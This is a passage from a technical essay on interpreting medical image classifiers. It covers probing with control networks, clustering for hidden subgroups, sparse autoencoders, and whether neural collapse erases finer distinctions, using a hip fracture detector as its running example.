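Suppose there are 1,000 fractures with two possible labels. The first 100 labels cost one bit each. If the probe fitted to them gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, each of the next 400 costs $-\log_2 0.7$, or 0.51 bits. If the refitted probe reaches 0.9, the last 500 cost 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 382 bits. With features that only allow 0.6 after the first 100 cases, but also 0.9 after 500, the total is 471. The final probes are equally good, yet the second set of features took more examples to learn from. (These numbers are invented.)

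In Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe for parts of speech was right 97.8% of the time on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% of the time on a version with random weights above the word level, but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained network and 294,000 with the random one. On another layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the code for the random tags was still much longer. Code length does depend on the probe. As *CANDOR* (2026), a paper on medical image networks, points out, it measures what a chosen family of classifiers can extract.

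A learning curve gives much of the same information with less theory. The researcher refits the probe on 50, 100, 200 and 400 labelled fractures and plots the test scores for the diagnostic network and its controls. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained language networks almost matched trained ones when the probe had plenty of data, but fell clearly behind when the probe had less. For a medical team with a few hundred labelled cases, a learning curve is probably the easiest of these checks to add.

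### Should probes be simple?

Most of the advice above favours small probes, and some researchers think this is a mistake. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from what it means for features to contain information about an attribute. The standard measure is mutual information, $I(T;R)$, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the attribute $T$ disappear once one has the features $R$. Any probe gives a lower limit for it:

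$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the features, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error in bits. A probe with lower error brings the lower bound closer to the true mutual information, so one should use the best probe available, however large. On this view there is "no difference" between a probe that has learned the task and features that encode it.

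The inequality is correct, but the same paper shows that if no two inputs produce identical features, the features contain exactly as much information about the attribute as the input does. A radiologist can see displacement on the X-ray, so researchers would know before running any experiment that a hip detector's features contain information about it. The same would be true of most networks with random weights. The paper concludes that researchers need a proper definition of how easy an attribute is to extract.

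Choosing a probe only for its simplicity doesn't work either. *Pareto Probing*, which shares several authors with that paper, found that if we consider only simple probes, plain word labels and random features almost always beat BERT, a well-known language model, on simple grammar tasks. An attribute may also be present in a form that a linear probe misses. *Pareto Probing* recommends fitting probes of many sizes and reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

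In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) makes the choice of probe depend on the researcher's goal. Oakden-Rayner seems to have meant that training the hip detector had produced features for fracture character, not just that the X-ray's information had survived inside the network, which would offer little reassurance. A linear probe suits her claim best, because the detector's final layer can also combine features only linearly. A larger probe is still worth running in case the linear one fails, provided it is run on the same control networks.

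### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team fits the same kind of linear probe to each of three networks of the same design. It tests the probes on 1,000 fractures, 700 of them displaced, from patients whose images were not used to train the networks or the probes.

| Source of the prediction | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "displaced" | 700 | 70% |
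| Random-weight network | 800 | 80% |
| Photograph-trained network | 860 | 86% |
| Diagnostic network | 880 | 88% |

The diagnostic network scores 18 points above guessing, which shows that its features encode displacement. A network with random weights already scores 10 points above guessing, so a paper that reported only the 18-point gap could overstate the effect of diagnostic training. Although the random-weight network is untrained, its features preserve enough of the image for a linear probe to pick up displacement, or something correlated with it.

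The next 6 points, from 80% to 86%, come from training on photographs. Such training tends to produce features for edges and outlines, and displacement changes a bone's outline. This gain can't reflect medical learning, because the training included no X-rays.

The interpretation of the last 2 points depends on the diagnostic network's starting weights. If it started from the photograph-trained weights, training on fractures made displacement slightly easier to read out, but most of what the probe uses was already there. If it started from random weights, like the Adelaide detector, training on fractures raised the score from about 80% to 88%. Training on photographs alone produces three quarters of that gain, so the gain is weak evidence that the network learned anything specific to broken bones.

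The last gap, of 20 fractures, might also be due to chance. How likely that is depends on how often exactly one of the two probes was right. If there were 40 such cases, and the diagnostic network's probe was right in 30 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. If there were 200, split 110 to 90, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

On the other hand, the 2-point gap may understate the difference between the networks. Surgeons often disagree about displacement, and if 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect readout would score only about 90%. Both networks would then be close to that limit, and a learning curve might distinguish them better than final accuracy. None of the gaps shows that the diagnosis depends on displacement.

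### When a readout fails

A property can be present in the features even when the probing score is low, though Belinkov notes that researchers have often taken a low score to mean that it is missing. Muthyala and colleagues showed this with chest X-rays. They altered tiny parts of the images, for example by blurring a few pixels, and used linear probes on five frozen transformers to tell altered images from clean ones. With the usual summary of the whole image, the probes mostly did little better than guessing. When the team took features from the same run of the same network but pooled only those of the patches that covered the alteration, the AUC was close to 1.

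They also checked whether the raw pixels contained the signal. For one kind of blur, a linear probe on the pixels scored 0.498 even when given the relevant location, while a network trained on the task scored 0.983. Without the second result, they might have concluded that the image lacked the signal, when in fact the linear probe couldn't detect it.

The probe scored well only when someone marked where the alteration was. The team repeated the test with real calcifications, nodules and masses, and pooling inside the marked region gave an AUC of at least 0.899 for every network and type of lesion. Some of this may come from recognising lung tissue, because the comparison regions were random patches of other images. Still, a failed readout from averaged features doesn't show that the finding is missing from the network's features.

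In the kidney paper, the best probe on frozen features scored 0.605, and the same network scored 0.840 after the team retrained all its weights for the task. So the scans contained much more information about the abnormality than the probe could extract. But retraining can create new features, so the higher score doesn't show that the frozen network had already encoded the abnormality.

### When a score is too good

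A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the attribute instead of the attribute itself. Suppose that in the invented example, 80% of the displaced fractures but only 20% of the undisplaced ones were X-rayed on a portable machine, because those patients were in too much pain to move. A probe that detected only the machine would correctly classify 560 displaced and 240 undisplaced fractures, or 800 out of 1,000, the same score as the random-weight network.

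The simplest remedy is to score the probe separately on each machine's images. Another is to compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did for language models. A probe in that study could score well just by detecting a position in the text, so the study trained a second probe on real labels shuffled among cases at the same position. The original probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had detected more than position. With hips, one would shuffle the labels among fractures imaged on the same machine. A probe that detects only which machine took the image would score equally well when trained on the shuffled labels.

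Patient overlap inflates scores in a similar way. One patient may have several X-rays showing the same fracture, pelvis and perhaps old hip replacement. If some are in the training group and others in the test group, the probe can match a test image to a patient it was trained on and repeat that patient's label. The data therefore have to be split by patient, not by image, as they were in Adelaide and in the large public collection that Muthyala and colleagues used. Ideally, the diagnostic network was not trained on the test patients either, because its features may be unusually well separated for its training images.

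Even with a clean split, training and test images from one hospital share the same machines and local habits. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, warns that good linear probing scores on well-curated benchmarks may overstate how robust the features are in more varied clinical settings. To check whether a score holds elsewhere, a team has to run the frozen network and fitted probe, unchanged, on X-rays from another hospital.

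## Can finer attributes be found in a network before anyone has labelled them?

A probe needs labels for the attribute it reads, so it can only test for attributes researchers have already thought of. The alternative is to look for structure in the network's features first, then ask an expert what it corresponds to. Researchers have done this by examining what single units respond to, grouping cases with similar features, and training another network to split the features into simpler parts.

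### Asking experts what a unit responds to

Mammograms are useful for testing this because radiologists already have an agreed vocabulary for describing them. The American College of Radiology's BI-RADS lexicon lists the features a report may describe, such as masses and the shape of their margins, calcifications (deposits of calcium), and breast density. If a network's units respond to features in the lexicon that were not in its training labels, the network has learned finer attributes than it was trained to predict.

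In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) took four networks already trained on photographs and trained them further on mammogram patches labelled only as containing cancer or not. The networks reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89. The team then ran a separate set of patches through each network and kept the ones that produced the strongest responses in each unit of the last pattern-detecting layer. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist looked at these patches, with the responding region highlighted, and wrote down what they saw.

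They annotated 134 units. Some responded to masses with spiky edges, others to calcifications, distorted tissue or fatty breast texture, all of which are in the BI-RADS lexicon, and one responded to the chest muscle, which isn't. Some units responded to a mixture of features, such as masses and calcifications, and others had no clear connection with breast cancer. Wu and colleagues report significant overlap with the lexicon, but they call their comparison qualitative and don't count how many of the 134 units matched. They had also chosen some of the units because their top patches mostly showed cancer, so the sample may make the networks look better than they are.

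Several of the same researchers went further in a second paper. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, trained a photograph-trained ResNet-152 to sort mammogram patches into normal, benign and malignant. Its last pattern-detecting layer has 2,048 units, too many to annotate, so they ranked the units by their influence on the network's decisions:

$$\text{influence of unit } j \text{ on class } c = w_{c,j} \times \max_r a_j(r)$$

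Here $a_j(r)$ is the unit's response in region $r$ of the image, and $w_{c,j}$ is its weight for that class in the final layer. The ranking value is nearly the same as one term $w_j f_j$ in the weighted sum that produces a score, but the network averages a unit's responses over the regions before weighting them, while the ranking takes the largest one. A unit with a single strong response in a small area therefore ranks higher than it would if units were ranked by their contribution to the score.

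For each class, the team selected the 20 units that were most often influential. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined these 60 units, and at least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon for 45 of them. One unit responded to harmless calcifications in blood vessels, another to malignant calcifications of varied shapes, and a third to masses with smooth edges. The labels distinguished harmless calcifications from malignant ones but did not distinguish calcifications from masses, yet the network developed different units for calcifications and masses.

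DeepMiner also uses the names to explain individual results. For a new mammogram, it takes the eight most influential units and prints the experts' descriptions of up to five. Wu and colleagues checked these descriptions against the radiologists' reports, using a score that averages how similar the words in two texts are in meaning. The score was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. These numbers are hard to interpret because they don't report what a description would score against another patient's report. Any two texts about breast lesions share many words, so that baseline could be quite high. The Adelaide team's BLEU scores had the same problem.

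One of the paper's examples shows how a unit's label can mislead. The network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the unit that most influenced the decision was one the experts had labelled as a detector of calcified vessels, a benign finding. The paper presents this as help in understanding the mistake. But a unit can rank first for "malignant" only if its response raises the malignant score, which would be odd for a detector of harmless vessels. Perhaps the unit also responds to something the experts never saw.

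That could easily happen, since the experts saw only the patches with the strongest responses. A unit whose top twenty patches all show smooth masses may respond half as strongly to a hundred other things, and those weaker responses also enter the score. The threshold for success was also low, as one expert out of two was enough, and people are good at finding a theme in a page of pictures. Most importantly, nobody annotated a control network. A unit that learned from photographs to respond to smooth, round edges would presumably respond to smooth masses in mammograms, and an expert would name it after them. So DeepMiner shows that a cancer network has many units with recognisable medical content, but not that training on cancer produced them.

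### Sorting cases into groups

A coarse label can hide different kinds of patient, which may matter more to a doctor than patterns in the image. When a class contains unrecognised subsets, the network may perform much worse on some of them than its overall figures indicate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and they found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

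For the hip fractures, they found the weak spots by labelling subsets by hand. For chest X-rays, they started from the errors. A radiologist reviewed a public network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain but 0.77 on cases without, which are the patients who still need treatment. This gap was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87.

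The team then tested whether an algorithm could have found this without the radiologist. They applied k-means clustering to the features of all the collapsed lungs. This method places $k$ centres among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps. They tried two to five clusters and looked for pairs with very different error rates. In the pair they selected, 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster. Anyone looking at a few dozen images from each cluster would probably have noticed the difference.

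The same method failed on X-rays of arms and legs labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network did much better on abnormal images with metal implants (AUC 0.98) than on those with degenerative joint disease (0.76), yet implants were almost equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%). The team reports no clustering results for the hip detector.

There is good reason to expect clustering to find groups on which a network does badly. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, point out that a network's output depends only on its features. If two kinds of case had the same distribution of features, the network would do equally well on both. So when it does worse on one kind, its features must separate the two to some degree, and the larger the difference in performance, the greater the separation must be. The hip detector missed more of the subtle fractures than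 of the moderately displaced ones, so its features must differ between them. It caught 98.3% of mildly displaced fractures and 99.6% of severely displaced ones, so its error rates give much less reason to think its features separate those two groups, though they may still do so.

### Using clusters in place of labels

Sohoni and colleagues turned this idea into a method called GEORGE. They first train an ordinary network on the coarse labels and take the features just before its final layer. Within each class, they compress the features to fewer dimensions and cluster them. They choose the number of clusters automatically, using a criterion that favours compact clusters that are far apart. Ordinary k-means tended to miss small groups, so they split the data into too many clusters and then discard the spurious ones.

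In the second stage, they train a new network and treat each cluster as if it were a labelled subclass. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all images, which lets a network neglect a rare group. GEORGE reduces the error of whichever cluster is doing worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the clusters, $n_c$ is the number of images in a cluster, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's output $f(x_i)$ is from the coarse label $y_i$.

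They tested it on images whose finer kinds had been recorded, but did not use those records in the clustering. Recall is the share of a hidden kind's images that fell in its best-matching cluster, and precision is the share of that cluster's images that belonged to the hidden kind.

| Coarse class | Hidden kind | Share of class | Runs that found it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
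| Water-birds | Photographed on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land-birds | Photographed on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Digits from 5 to 9 | The digit 8, made rare | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Blond people | Men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign skin lesions | No coloured patch in the picture | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign skin lesions | Needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

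In the first row, 1,000 water-birds would include 50 on land. The best cluster contains about 45 of them, along with nearly 200 birds on water. A person browsing that cluster might well not notice what its birds had in common. Clustering worked much better on the skin lesions. About half of the pictures of benign lesions included a brightly coloured patch unrelated to the lesion, and clustering separated these pictures almost perfectly once the team merged the clusters without patches.

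The last row comes closest to a real discovery, because the finer labels that came with the task recorded only the patches. In 70% of runs, the lesions without a patch split again. The team then found that at least 77% of one cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% of each other cluster. Doctors had found these lesions harder to judge, and the network was also less accurate on them. Its AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images and 0.875 on the lesions that needed a biopsy. Even here, the team needed biopsy records to identify what the cluster was.

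Knowing about a weak group doesn't always help to fix it. Retraining on the clusters raised accuracy on the worst group of birds from 63% to 76%, and on blond men from 40% to 54%. It changed almost nothing on the skin lesions. Even retraining with the true subclass labels didn't help there, so better clusters would not have helped either.

Sohoni and colleagues also tried clustering features from BiT, a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images, instead of features from the network they had trained for the task. On the faces, this raised the precision of the cluster of blond men from 0.14 to 0.93, with a recall of 0.68, and retraining on the new clusters brought accuracy on that group to about 87%. On the other datasets, including the skin lesions, GEORGE did better with the task-trained network. A clear cluster may therefore reflect what is easy to see in the pictures,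 whichever network supplies the features.

The newer CAPRA method produces groups that people can understand, but only for attributes chosen in advance, such as age, sex or image quality. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to predict these attributes from the image, then use a small set of images with known attributes to correct the predicted probabilities. On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups agreed with the true values of the most troublesome attribute in 83% of cases, compared with about 37% for groups based only on the image and for groups made by clustering explanation heatmaps. On skin lesions, CAPRA reached 82% and both alternatives were under 30%. On chest X-rays, however, the heatmap clusters matched the direction of the X-ray better than CAPRA's groups did (84% against 70%).

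The comparison is slightly unfair to the clustering methods, because CAPRA is given labels for the attributes on which it is scored and they aren't. Li and colleagues say that CAPRA is not a method for finding latent groups. Their results do suggest that a few labels can help a lot. On the retinal images, most of the improvement came by the time 5% of the data was labelled. For a hospital that wants to know whether its fracture detector is less accurate for elderly patients, labelling a small sample is probably a better use of time than clustering. But it won't reveal a group that nobody has thought of, such as the lesions that needed a biopsy.

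### Splitting units into simpler parts

The units that responded to masses and calcifications together point to a general difficulty with naming units. A layer has a limited number of units, and the images may contain many more patterns than that, so one unit often takes part in representing several. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites a list of features $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then rebuilds the original list from it:

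$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in $z$ are called latents. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalises descriptions that use many latents at once. Neither part uses labels. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on cancer tissue, uses this form to turn 1,536 features into 12,288 latents, and treats each latent as a candidate concept.

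A small invented example shows why the penalty can separate patterns. Suppose a layer has only two units, and that a crack in the bone gives the features (1, 0), a step in its outline gives (0, 1), and a tilt of the head gives (0.7, 0.7). Both units respond to tilt, so neither has a clean meaning. An autoencoder with two latents, one for cracks and one for steps, can rebuild a tilted head as 0.7 of each, at a penalty of 1.4 times $\lambda$. With a third latent for tilt alone it can rebuild the same features as 1 of that, at a penalty of only 1 times $\lambda$. If tilted heads are common enough, training will favour the second description. (This assumes that every latent's pattern has a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the latents and enlarge the decoder's weights to avoid the penalty.)

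The example works because tilt is a pattern that recurs by itself. The formula favours short descriptions, but these may not match a radiologist's concepts, so one has to check.

### Autoencoders on medical networks

Published work on breast and chest images mostly checks this without asking a doctor. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the features of Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and their reports. It picked the ten latents that were most active on average in images with a mass, did the same for suspicious calcifications, and tested whether these latents responded inside the boxes annotators had drawn. On a precision scale from 0 to 1, the best latent for masses scored 0.316 and the best for calcifications scored 0.278. In each group of ten, three scored below 0.01. One strongly active latent responded to a patch of background whether or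 not the image had a calcification.

Scores were much lower when the features came from Mammo-CLIP before its further training to detect these findings, and no latent scored above 0.085. This difference does not establish that the further training produced the concepts, because Nakka trained his only autoencoder on features from the further-trained network and reused it for the earlier one, which puts the earlier one at a disadvantage. Masses and calcifications were also the labels used in the further training, so finding latents for them is not the same as finding an attribute nobody had labelled.

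*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) studied chest X-rays using a similar network, MedCLIP, and had another AI model, MedGemma, name the latents. It reports that individual latents were easier to interpret than the network's original features. Since MedCLIP also learned from radiology reports, which name findings outright, this too is weak evidence about what a network can learn from coarse labels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies automatic judging to the chest drain problem, with an AI model deciding whether the image regions where a latent is most active show a collapsed lung or something that merely accompanies one, like a tube or an electrode.

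Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, using about 910,000 slices from CT and MRI scans. They studied three networks: BiomedParse, which is trained on medical images; the general-purpose DINOv3; and, as a control, a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. To test the latents, they had MedGemma describe each one from the images that activated it most. A second run of MedGemma was then given the same images and five descriptions to choose from. It picked the right description for 83 of 100 latents from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

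This was a fairly easy test. The team used only the 100 latents that scored best on a measure of consistency. The wrong descriptions came from other latents, so the judge may often have only had to tell an abdominal CT from, say, a head MRI. The scans also showed normal anatomy, so the latents concern organs, scan types and viewing planes, not disease. Wesp and colleagues say expert evaluation is a key next step.

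Experts played a larger part in a study of prostate tissue, where they did their work before the latents were named. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) wanted latents for the individual arrangements in their paper *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. They first trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on biopsies, without labels. Then they trained it further on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined the arrangements, so that a small set of latents would predict each outline. This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 latents.

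On samples outlined by other pathologists, the named latents detected most arrangements well. The AUC was 0.949 for cords of cells and 0.899 for cribriform (sieve-like) glands, but only 0.759 for poorly formed glands. The sum of the cribriform latents also worked on biopsies from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.849. But some of the names are imprecise. Of the 12 latents assigned to solid groups of cells, only three matched solid groups better than they matched any other arrangement. The names also depend on the pathologists' outlines, so the method is closer to a probe with a restricted choice of inputs than to a way of discovering attributes.

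### Do simpler methods do as well?

If the attribute already has labels, a linear probe on the original features often works as well as the named latents. Zafeiriou and colleagues fitted one to recognise the most aggressive pattern of prostate cancer. On samples from the collection used for naming, held out of training for this test, the probe's AUC was 0.917 to 0.969, depending on the pathologist who provided the reference, and the latents' was 0.915 to 0.980. On samples from outside that collection, the probe's AUC varied more widely, from 0.540 to 0.968, while the latents' ranged from 0.846 to 0.919. The latents may therefore transfer more reliably, though their highest AUC on the outside samples was lower than the probe's.

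Wesp and colleagues found that classifiers for anatomy performed worse on latents than on the original features. The original features of the two trained networks gave AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912, and the best sets of latents recovered 90% and 93% of this. They also report that ten latents recovered 88% of BiomedParse's performance, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80. This percentage makes the result look better than it is, because guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would already recover 55%.

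A more serious criticism is that autoencoders may produce convincing latents from almost anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from known patterns. Three of the four found only 7–9% of the patterns, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The team then used features from real networks to compare properly trained autoencoders with versions in which the patterns, or the way the latents switch on, were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. For predicting labels from the latents, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively.

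One can also randomise the network being studied and train the autoencoder properly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this with language models and found that automatic interpretability scores were similar for random and trained networks. One explanation the paper considers is that the input already consists of sparse patterns, which random layers largely preserve. X-rays may also consist of such patterns, in which case an autoencoder could find a latent for the edge of the femur even in a random network.

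The results on scans give some evidence against this worry. Latents from Wesp and colleagues' random-weight network reached AUCs of only 0.606 to 0.651 for anatomy, far below those of the trained networks, although the autoencoder could often rebuild its features almost as accurately as theirs. The result for consistency is less clear, because the random network scored 0.038 to 0.202 depending on the autoencoder's settings, which overlaps with BiomedParse's range of 0.036 to 0.394. DINOv3, which had no particular medical training, scored highest at 0.356 to 0.714. The naming test was the one most like the automatic scores that had not distinguished random language models from trained ones, but the team left the random network out of it because its latents had done so poorly on the earlier measures.

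Two autoencoders trained on the same features from different random starts can also find different sets of latents, as earlier work cited by Zafeiriou and colleagues showed. Their own results were mostly stable over seven runs, with AUCs that varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six arrangements, but in every run the pathologists' outlines had guided the latents towards the same targets. Without such guidance, a latent that looks like a new sign of disease ought at least to reappear in a second run.

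A better test of any of these names would mix units or latents from a diagnostic network with some from a control network, and show them to experts who don't know which network each came from. The experts would name what they see and use the names to predict how strongly each unit or latent responds to new images, including ones that activate it only moderately. DeepMiner's two experts reviewed 60 units, so a test of that size should be feasible.

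## Why would training on coarse labels leave finer distinctions in the features?

Displaced and undisplaced fractures carried the same label, so training never rewarded the Adelaide detector for distinguishing them. If a probe can still separate them using the detector's features, there are three plausible reasons.

One possible reason is that displacement helps with the diagnosis, since a step in the outline of the bone is also a sign of fracture. If so, training on fractures should make displacement easier to read out, but not attributes that don't help to find a fracture, such as whether the hip is left or right.

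Information about displacement may also survive from the input image. It is visible in the pixels, the layers pass on much of what they receive, and training may not push the network to discard it. If so, displacement should be almost as easy to read from a network with random weights, and probes should succeed on many attributes that have nothing to do with fractures.

The last possibility is earlier training on photographs, which gives a network features for edges and outlines before it receives any X-rays. If so, a network trained only on photographs should do about as well as the diagnostic one. How much this pretraining matters probably depends on the amount of medical data. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that starting from photograph-trained weights helped with fine distinctions when a new task had few images, but that the advantage shrank quickly as the dataset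 grew. Photographs can't explain the Adelaide result, since that detector started from random weights.

| Why displacement can be read out | Readout from random weights | Readout from photographs only | Effect of training on fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps with the diagnosis | Clearly worse | Clearly worse | Readout improves |
| Training doesn't remove it | About as good | About as good | Little change |
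| It came from photographs | Clearly worse | About as good | Little change |

The two middle columns compare control networks with the diagnostic network. More than one reason can apply to the same network. For example, a network might learn a feature for outlines from photographs, and training on fractures might then sharpen it.

### The case for expecting the opposite

There is also a good argument that displacement should not be readable at all. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three common network designs on seven standard image collections, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They observed what they called neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of images with the same label moved towards a single point for each class, and the class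 averages moved to equal distances from one another.

Training can go on changing a network that makes no mistakes. A fracture with a score of 0.88 still has a loss of −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and training can reduce this by pushing the score towards 1. Training usually penalises large weights as well. The network can then give every fracture a very high score with the smallest penalty by giving them all the same features, the ones that suit the final layer best. A difference between the features of displaced and undisplaced fractures would not help reduce the loss.

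Many proofs of neural collapse make this argument precise by treating the features as free variables, as if the network could assign any features to any image. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) still use this simplification in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) object that it leaves out the images, so it can't show whether it matters that two kinds of image with the same label look different. Wu and Mondelli (2025) took the data into account in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* and still proved that training can reach a collapsed state in an idealised three-layer network.

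In the toy network from earlier, the two fractures had the same score but different features. Full collapse would make their features identical, so no probe on the last layer could tell them apart. This could happen even if the network relied on displacement to find the second fracture, because the network could detect displacement in an early layer and merge it with other signs of fracture by the last layer.

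### Small is not absent

The usual measure of collapse, called NC1, compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between them:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(S_W S_B^{+}\big)$$

$$S_W = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c)(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad S_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $h_i^{(c)}$ is the features of the $i$-th image in that class. $\mu_c$ is the average of the features in class $c$, and $\mu_G$ is the average of the class averages. $S_W$ describes how images vary around their own class average, and $S_B$ describes how the class averages vary around $\mu_G$. Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse $S_B^{+}$ is the matrix equivalent of dividing by $S_B$, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the result. With a single feature, NC1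 is the variance within classes divided by $C$ times the variance between them.

Suppose that one feature averages 0 for sound hips and 10 for fractures. Among the fractures, half are displaced and average 10.05, while the undisplaced half average 9.95. Individual images scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 0.01. (All of this is invented.) The variance within the fracture class is 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.0026. For sound hips it is 0.0001, so the average is 0.00135. Each class average lies 5 from the overall average, which makes the variance between classes 25. This gives

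$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.00135}{25} = 0.000027$$

The fractures would look like a single dot on a graph of all the hips. If the scatter follows a normal curve, a linear probe with its cut-off at 10 would still misclassify fewer than one fracture in three million, because each group's average is five standard deviations from the cut-off.

The probe needs a large weight to use such a small gap, and the usual penalty discourages large weights. Rescaling the feature using only the fractures solves this, because the gap is then large compared with the feature's spread. If a researcher rescales it using all the hips, the gap stays tiny and the readout may fail even though the feature contains the information.

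NC1 can also miss a large difference. It only counts variation in directions in which the class averages differ, and with two classes there is just one such direction. If displacement shifts the features at right angles to that direction, NC1 doesn't change. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learned to classify living things by species, and whose features kept the variation within a species at right angles to the differences between species. But the paper's explanations for why the model didn't collapse don't apply to a fracture detector. One is that the training used 952,000 classes, whereas collapse theory usually assumes fewer classes than features. Another is that the targets for the classes came from the text of their biological names, which already places related species near one another.

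### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues directly tested whether collapse destroys finer distinctions. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, its features collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

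To find out how much of the original labelling the features retained, the team compressed the last-layer features to two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that keeps similar cases close together. They split each merged class into two groups by k-means clustering, then trained a linear classifier on the uncompressed features to predict the ten groups. It classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as well as the same design trained on all ten labels. The team told the algorithm to look for two groups in each merged class and chose the matching of groups to class names that scored highest. Neither choice could explain a score this high, because groups unrelated to the original classes would have scored about 50%.

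The original classes became visible early in training, and the effect of the merged labels came later. The smaller clusters were still there even after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images). A DenseNet, the kind of network used in Adelaide, gave similar results. The clusters also didn't depend on the network doing worse on one of the two classes, which was the GEORGE team's reason for expecting separate groups.

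Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler case. The data are four clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. The network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights leading into it. After a certain number of steps, the features of two points from the same cloud are much closer together than those of two points from different clouds with the same label. This happens because the weights line up with the centres of the clouds more than with the noise in individual points.

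The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, while the hidden units' responses are still small, so it can't show that the distinction survives to the late stage when collapse is supposed to happen. It also assumes that the centres of the clouds are at right angles to one another, so that two clouds with the same label are no more alike than two with different labels, which is hardly true of fractures.

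### When the finer classes look alike

Dogs and airplanes have very little in common, so a network trained to give them the same label probably needs different features to recognize each. It would then learn the finer distinction while learning the coarse task. Two kinds of fracture share many signs, however, so a network might be able to label them using features that respond to both.

Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 natural groups of five. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 group labels. Bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together, though separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When the team used 20 random groups instead, the classes within a group separated much better. They judged the mixing from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, and a linear probe on the full features might still separate two classes that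 overlap in such a plot. So the distinction between crabs and lobsters is much weaker, but not necessarily gone.

The network's design matters too. VGG, an older and plainer design, did not separate the original CIFAR-10 classes within the merged pairs, even early in training, and the team doesn't know why.

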